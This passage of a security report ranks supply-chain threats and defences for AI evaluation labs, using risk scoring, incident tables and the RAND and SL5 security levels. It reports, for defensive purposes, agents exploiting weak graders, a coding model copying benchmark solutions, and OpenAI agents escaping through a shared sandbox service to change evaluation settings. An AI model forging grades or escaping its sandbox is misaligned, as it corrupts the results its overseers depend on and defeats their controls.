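Provenance can't show that source code is harmless. SLSA states that its levels don't cover the quality of code or the honesty of its producer. If LiteLLM's attacker had hidden the malware in a change that a maintainer accepted, the record would still have listed the official repository, the correct revision and the genuine pipeline. But users would have known which code to examine, and investigators could later have found every release that contained the malicious change.

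A package's SLSA level does not apply to its dependencies. A harness built at Level 3 may install a library at Level 0, which then runs with the harness's permissions. The laboratory has to check each dependency separately, which is slow for a harness with hundreds of them. It can start with packages that run in the same environment as access keys or graders.

An evaluation record can also be accurate when the test itself is flawed. The Terminal-Bench task that accepted a file containing every number below ten million would still accept it if the harness, dataset and transcript had valid signatures. A record of AISI's network test would have been valid even though the models started with too much access. A reviewer could have found that error by comparing the recorded permissions with the test's design, but only if the design specified what access the models should have.

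## Which threats and defences come first

A laboratory can't check every package, extension, gateway and grader with equal care, so it has to decide what to protect first. Engineers face the same problem with possible faults in a product, and many of them score each fault using a method called failure mode and effects analysis.

### Severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection

The engineers rate each fault from 1 to 10 for severity (S), likelihood of occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D). They multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number (RPN = S × O × D) from 1 to 1,000, and start with the fault that has the highest number.

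Suppose an evaluation team rates two threats this way. It gives malicious packages a severity of 7 because their code can reach keys and graders, a likelihood of 9 because attackers publish them constantly, and a detection rating of 4 because security companies often find them within hours. The score is 7 × 9 × 4 = 252. A gateway that secretly sends test questions to a weaker model gets 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 9 for detection, which gives 162, so the team would deal with packages first.

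*Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) criticises this way of choosing. The ratings are ordinal, which means they rank faults without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the ratings assumes that such distances exist, so the calculation is invalid, according to Quality Digest.

If the team changed its likelihood scale so that a threat with no public cases, such as the gateway, got a 4 instead of a 2, while packages stayed at 9, the gateway's score would rise to 9 × 4 × 9 = 324. It would then rank above packages, even though the actual risks hadn't changed and packages were still the likelier threat. The method can also give very different faults the same score. A fault rated 10, 2 and 5 scores 100, as does one rated 2, 10 and 5, although the first might ruin a release decision and the second is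 a frequent nuisance.

Multiplying the three ratings would make sense if they were real quantities. The yearly probability of an attack, times the chance that nobody notices it, times the damage from an unnoticed attack gives an expected loss. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for AI tooling. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, the car industry bodies AIAG and VDA have replaced the product with a table that looks up the three ratings together, so that low ratings on the other two can't cancel out a high severity.

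A laboratory can rank threats separately by frequency and by damage. It should defend against everything near the top of the damage ranking, however rare, and use frequency to order the rest. How hard a threat is to detect then helps it choose the type of defence. An alarm may be enough for a theft that shows up on a bill, but a forged score is harder to detect and needs a barrier or an independent check.

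### Two rankings of eight threats

Malicious packages are the most frequently recorded threat, although two security companies' counts for 2025 differ by a factor of about 45. Sonatype found 454,648 new ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*, while ReversingLabs found just over 10,000, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026).

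A few campaigns account for much of Sonatype's figure. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* reports that nearly 89% of the year's malicious packages appeared in the last quarter, and attributes most of that surge to a single automated campaign. One account published more than 150,000 packages in days, according to SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025*. The trend is uncertain too. ReversingLabs reported a rise of 73% in 2025, but *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 459,070 for 2024. If that count used Sonatype's method, the number hardly changed between 2024 and 2025.

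Most of these packages are on npm, the JavaScript registry, whereas AI research relies mainly on Python. By May 2026, Amazon's researchers had identified 188,538 malicious packages on npm and only 12 on PyPI, the Python registry, according to AWS's *Security research*. The low PyPI count probably reflects where Amazon looked more than how safe PyPI is. SANS also reports that Python projects have around 60 dependencies on average, compared with more than 1,100 for JavaScript projects. A laboratory that uses mostly Python is therefore less exposed than the total number of malicious packages suggests. But one malicious release of a popular package like LiteLLM can do more harm than 150,000 packages that hardly anyone installs.

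Stolen keys come next. This threat overlaps heavily with malicious packages, because stealing credentials was the main aim in about 52.5% of software supply chain incidents, according to a finding by the security company Rubrik cited in *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026).

No comparable counts exist for the other six threats, so their positions in the table are based on individual cases and partly on judgement. The damage ranking covers only harm to the validity of training or evaluation. It is based on how directly each threat could change a model or a score, and how many results one successful attack would affect.

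| Threat | Rank by frequency | Rank by damage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages | 1 | 2 | Attackers publish them constantly, and their code can run inside training and grading |
| Stolen keys | 2 | 8 | They are the usual aim of package attacks, but a key that only calls a model changes no score |
| Open inspectors | 3 | 5 | Attackers took over many exposed Ray servers and could have altered training files |
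| Forgeable grades | 4 | 1 | Agents often exploit weak graders, and the error goes straight into a score or reward |
| Malicious model files | 5 | 6 | Public hubs contain some, and their code runs wherever someone loads the model |
| Shared sandbox services | 6 | 4 | OpenAI's agents escaped through them and changed evaluation settings |
| Replaced extensions | 7 | 7 | The Cursor attack is the main case, and an extension mostly reaches one researcher's files |
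| Rerouted gateways | 8 | 3 | Researchers have only demonstrated the attack, but it could change every answer in a test |

Stolen keys drop more places than any other threat between the two rankings. Someone who steals a model key can run up a huge bill without affecting any result. A stolen publishing token is far more dangerous, but the table counts that harm under malicious packages.

Rerouted gateways rise the most. Ordinary criminals can sell credentials and computing power, but few people would pay them for a false safety score. Those most likely to want one are an insider, a rival company or a state, all of whom have good reason to stay hidden. The low frequency of this attack may therefore reflect criminals' lack of interest and investigators' lack of evidence as much as any difficulty in carrying it out.

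Forgeable grades are an unusual threat because the main risk comes from the model under test, which has an opportunity to forge its grade in every run without anyone breaking in from outside. Malicious packages are near the top of both rankings, so a laboratory should deal with them early.

### Which defences would have worked

Seven incidents give a rough test of nine defences. Two are attacks on LiteLLM, one through a poisoned scanner in March and one with an unrevoked key in October. The others are the altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, the theft of $600,000 in credits from METR, the cryptocurrency mining on Ray clusters, the escape of OpenAI's agents through a package mirror, and IQuest-Coder's copying of SWE-bench solutions.

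In the table, "stopped" means the defence would have prevented the main harm. "Limited" means it would have reduced the harm or worked only under certain conditions, and "missed" means it would have made little difference. For LiteLLM and Cursor, the entries describe a laboratory that used the product.

| Defence | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Cursor | METR | Ray | OpenAI | IQuest-Coder | Cost |
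|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Waiting before updates | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Low |
| 2. Pinning by hash | Stopped | Stopped | Limited | Missed | Missed | Limited | Missed | Low |
| 3. A working login on every server | Missed | Missed | Missed | Stopped | Stopped | Missed | Missed | Low |
| 4. Narrow, short-lived keys | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Missed | Medium |
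| 5. Alerts with automatic stops | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Missed | Medium |
| 6. Strict network limits | Limited | Limited | Limited | Missed | Stopped | Stopped | Missed | High |
| 7. Checking source and signature | Stopped | Limited | Limited | Missed | Missed | Limited | Missed | Medium |
| 8. Answers and graders out of the agent's reach | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Limited | Stopped | Medium |
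| 9. Independent re-scoring | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Limited | Missed | Low |

Cheap defences that would have stopped at least one incident come first. The rest follow in order of how many incidents they would have stopped or limited.

The cost ratings are also judgements, though a survey supports some of them. In *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022), 17 specialists rated 33 safeguards from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for cost. The safeguards with the highest ratio of usefulness to cost were protecting the main branch of a project's code, removing unused dependencies and pinning versions. Pinning was rated 2.2 for cost, and running an internal mirror 3.7. Building every dependency from its source code came last, partly because it helps only if somebody also reviews the code. The ratio has the same weakness as the risk priority number, but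 the gap between the best and worst safeguards is wide enough to be informative.

Waiting before installing new releases has become easier since that survey. Willison lists the package installers that now support it, including uv since December 2025 and npm since February 2026. Pip has accepted a simple waiting period since April. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff, who popularised the idea, examined ten supply chain attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. A one-week wait is therefore a reasonable default for research machines, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

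Some people object on moral grounds to waiting before installing new releases. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that those who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers and rely on them getting hacked first. The objection has some merit, even though security companies scan new releases anyway. A large laboratory could do its share by scanning packages during the wait and reporting what it finds.

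Waiting and pinning protect only the machines where someone has set them up. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* warns that companies struggle to audit experiments and other software they don't track, and much research code is of this kind. A laboratory should therefore include both settings in the standard image for every new machine.

Checking a package's source ranks lower because it takes more work and attackers have got around signatures. LiteLLM's October release had a valid signature, and the malicious packages in an attack on TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, even had valid provenance, according to ReversingLabs. The check is still worth making for packages that run beside a grader.

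Hamer and colleagues put broader defences first. They studied 106 reports on three cases (SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils) and matched 114 attack techniques to 73 recommended security tasks. Controlling access by role scored 90, monitoring 87 and protecting network boundaries 75, while the next task scored only 33. The top three correspond roughly to the fourth, fifth and sixth defences in the table. They help at many stages of an attack, so they score well when researchers count techniques. Waiting and pinning work at only one stage, but in the LiteLLM attacks that was enough to keep the malware off a user's machine. A laboratory needs both kinds, and waiting and pinning take days to set up instead of months.

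Independent re-scoring comes last, although it is one of the best checks against the most damaging threat. None of the seven incidents is a confirmed case of someone falsifying a safety score, so they provide little evidence of its value. Re-scoring would also have missed IQuest-Coder's cheating, because a copied solution is still correct and a second grader would pass it. It is still worth doing because the threat it guards against ranks highest for damage, and re-scoring a sample of 93 transcripts takes only about two days.

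### When the attacker is a state

The seven incidents involved criminals and AI agents. Most discussions of stronger attackers start from a scale that RAND (2024) proposed for protecting model weights. It matches five levels of attacker with five levels of security, and each security level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Added protection for the software supply chain |
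|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Check a program's reputation before using it |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Review suppliers' security |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Keep an inventory of software and hold suppliers to the laboratory's own standard |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Allow only approved programs and require SLSA Level 3 for all software |
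| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use only software from internal developers or extremely reliable suppliers |

RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach Level 5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, places frontier AI companies at about Level 3 in 2026. The boundaries between RAND's categories of attacker, which are based on resources and skill, have also become less certain. RAND defined them before OpenAI's models compromised the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network, so some attackers with little money may now have abilities that RAND expected only from richer ones.

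When the attacker is a state, waiting drops from first place to near the bottom of the list of defences. RAND reports that most advanced intruders remain undiscovered for years, far longer than any practical wait. A login is also less reliable, because a state may know of many flaws that nobody else does. Strict network limits, separate graders and checks on people with access come first instead.

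RAND recommends guarding against unknown flaws with independent layers of security: two at Level 3, four at Level 4 and eight at Level 5. If an attacker had a 30% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 9% with two layers (0.3²), 0.8% with four (0.3⁴) and 0.007% with eight (0.3⁸). This works only if the layers are independent, so two firewalls that a single stolen administrator key can switch off count as one layer.

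RAND's scale covers the theft of weights but not tampering. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) draft a standard for Level 5 that covers both. They plan for an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with up to $1 billion and knowledge far ahead of published research. Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft.

The standard would disconnect the whole development network from the internet. Within that network, the most important models would sit in more isolated areas, where machines run only code that the laboratory has tested and signed. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave. At one megabit per second, for example, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 185 days.

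Limiting outgoing data doesn't prevent tampering, because an attacker only has to bring something in, such as a changed line in a grader or a few hundred poisoned documents. To counter tampering, the draft requires code to be signed and all outside data to be held in a separate area until software and people have examined it. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that today's methods can't reliably detect poisoned data from a skilled attacker. The draft also doesn't yet include measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, so a laboratory that follows it still has to design its own defences against the model under test.

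The schedule also changes the order of work. The group behind the standard wants laboratories to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Secure buildings and special hardware take years to obtain, so a laboratory that may one day face attacks by a state has to start on them now, alongside cheaper measures that protect it sooner.

### A small evaluation group and a frontier laboratory

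Few organisations need Level 5 for everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company can choose different levels for different assets, such as Level 4 for its weights and Level 2 for its research ideas. They expect that most organisations that handle sensitive AI techniques can reach the first two levels quickly.

A ten-person group testing public models mainly has to protect its keys, its budget and the credibility of its results, since it has no secret weights to lose. A frontier laboratory has the same concerns, but it also trains models, runs thousands of agents at once and makes release decisions that may interest a state. The table shows where each might start, assuming that the frontier laboratory already has the low-cost defences.

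| Order | Small group testing public models | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A separate key for each project, with a hard spending limit | Sandboxes with no outside connection and no shared service that agents can write to |
| 2 | Pinned packages and a one-week wait | Graders and their settings on separate machines, with two people approving every change |
| 3 | A working login on every server | Independent re-scoring of every result that could affect a release |
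| 4 | Answers and graders out of the agent's reach | A direct connection to the model for important tests, without a gateway |
| 5 | Re-scoring a sample by hand | Alerts that stop a run automatically |

Keys come first for the small group because a large bill could put it out of business. METR's stolen credits were free, but few groups of ten could pay $600,000. A small group can also avoid some risks altogether by not running a gateway and by removing packages it doesn't use. If someone does install a malicious package, Trent advises assuming that attackers have every key the machine could reach, and replacing them all. Ten people with a written list of their keys could do this in an afternoon, whereas a frontier laboratory might need days just to find out which programs use which keys.

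The frontier laboratory starts with its sandboxes because its own models may be among the most capable attackers it faces, and they already run inside its systems. It also has enough staff for defences that would take up most of a small group's time, such as a second grading system.

Some small groups belong partly in the right-hand column. METR has few staff compared with a frontier laboratory, but it holds keys to unreleased models. When it works with those models, it needs protection close to the laboratory's own, since an attacker will choose whichever organisation is easier to enter. Small groups can keep this affordable, as METR does, by applying the strictest controls only to sensitive work.

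### Weaknesses of the rankings

Both the frequency ranking and the table of defences rely on incidents that somebody discovered and published. RAND's interviewees from national security agencies said the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies also have more reason to disclose an incident that forces customers to replace their keys than one that makes an internal test give the wrong score.

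Quiet tampering is the threat least likely to appear in such records. Suppose five laboratories had each suffered a falsified evaluation, and each case had a 5% chance of being both discovered and published. The chance that the public had heard of none of them would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The low ranks given to gateways and shared services for frequency could therefore be badly wrong.

The choice of incidents also affects which defences come first. Two of the seven incidents were attacks on the same package, LiteLLM, and they are the only two that pinning would have stopped. With a different selection, logins or network limits might have come first.

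Many of the counts come from companies that sell protection. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* makes fair points about the limits of waiting, then recommends filtering packages through a repository firewall, which the company sells. Its figures may still be accurate, but a vendor has little reason to count 150,000 packages from one account as a single campaign. Independent researchers could make the numbers more useful by counting campaigns and recording how many people installed each package.

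A laboratory can replace some of these guesses with its own measurements. For example, a security team could make 20 harmless changes to graders, gateway settings and stored transcripts in a test copy of the evaluation system, without telling the staff who normally check the results. If the staff find only six, the laboratory misses about 70% of such changes, and it can see which kinds. Twenty changes give only a rough estimate, and a real attacker would hide them better, so the miss rate in a real attack is probably higher. Even so, this is a measurement, unlike a detection rating of 7 out of 10, and the laboratory can repeat the test after adding each defence to see whether it helped.
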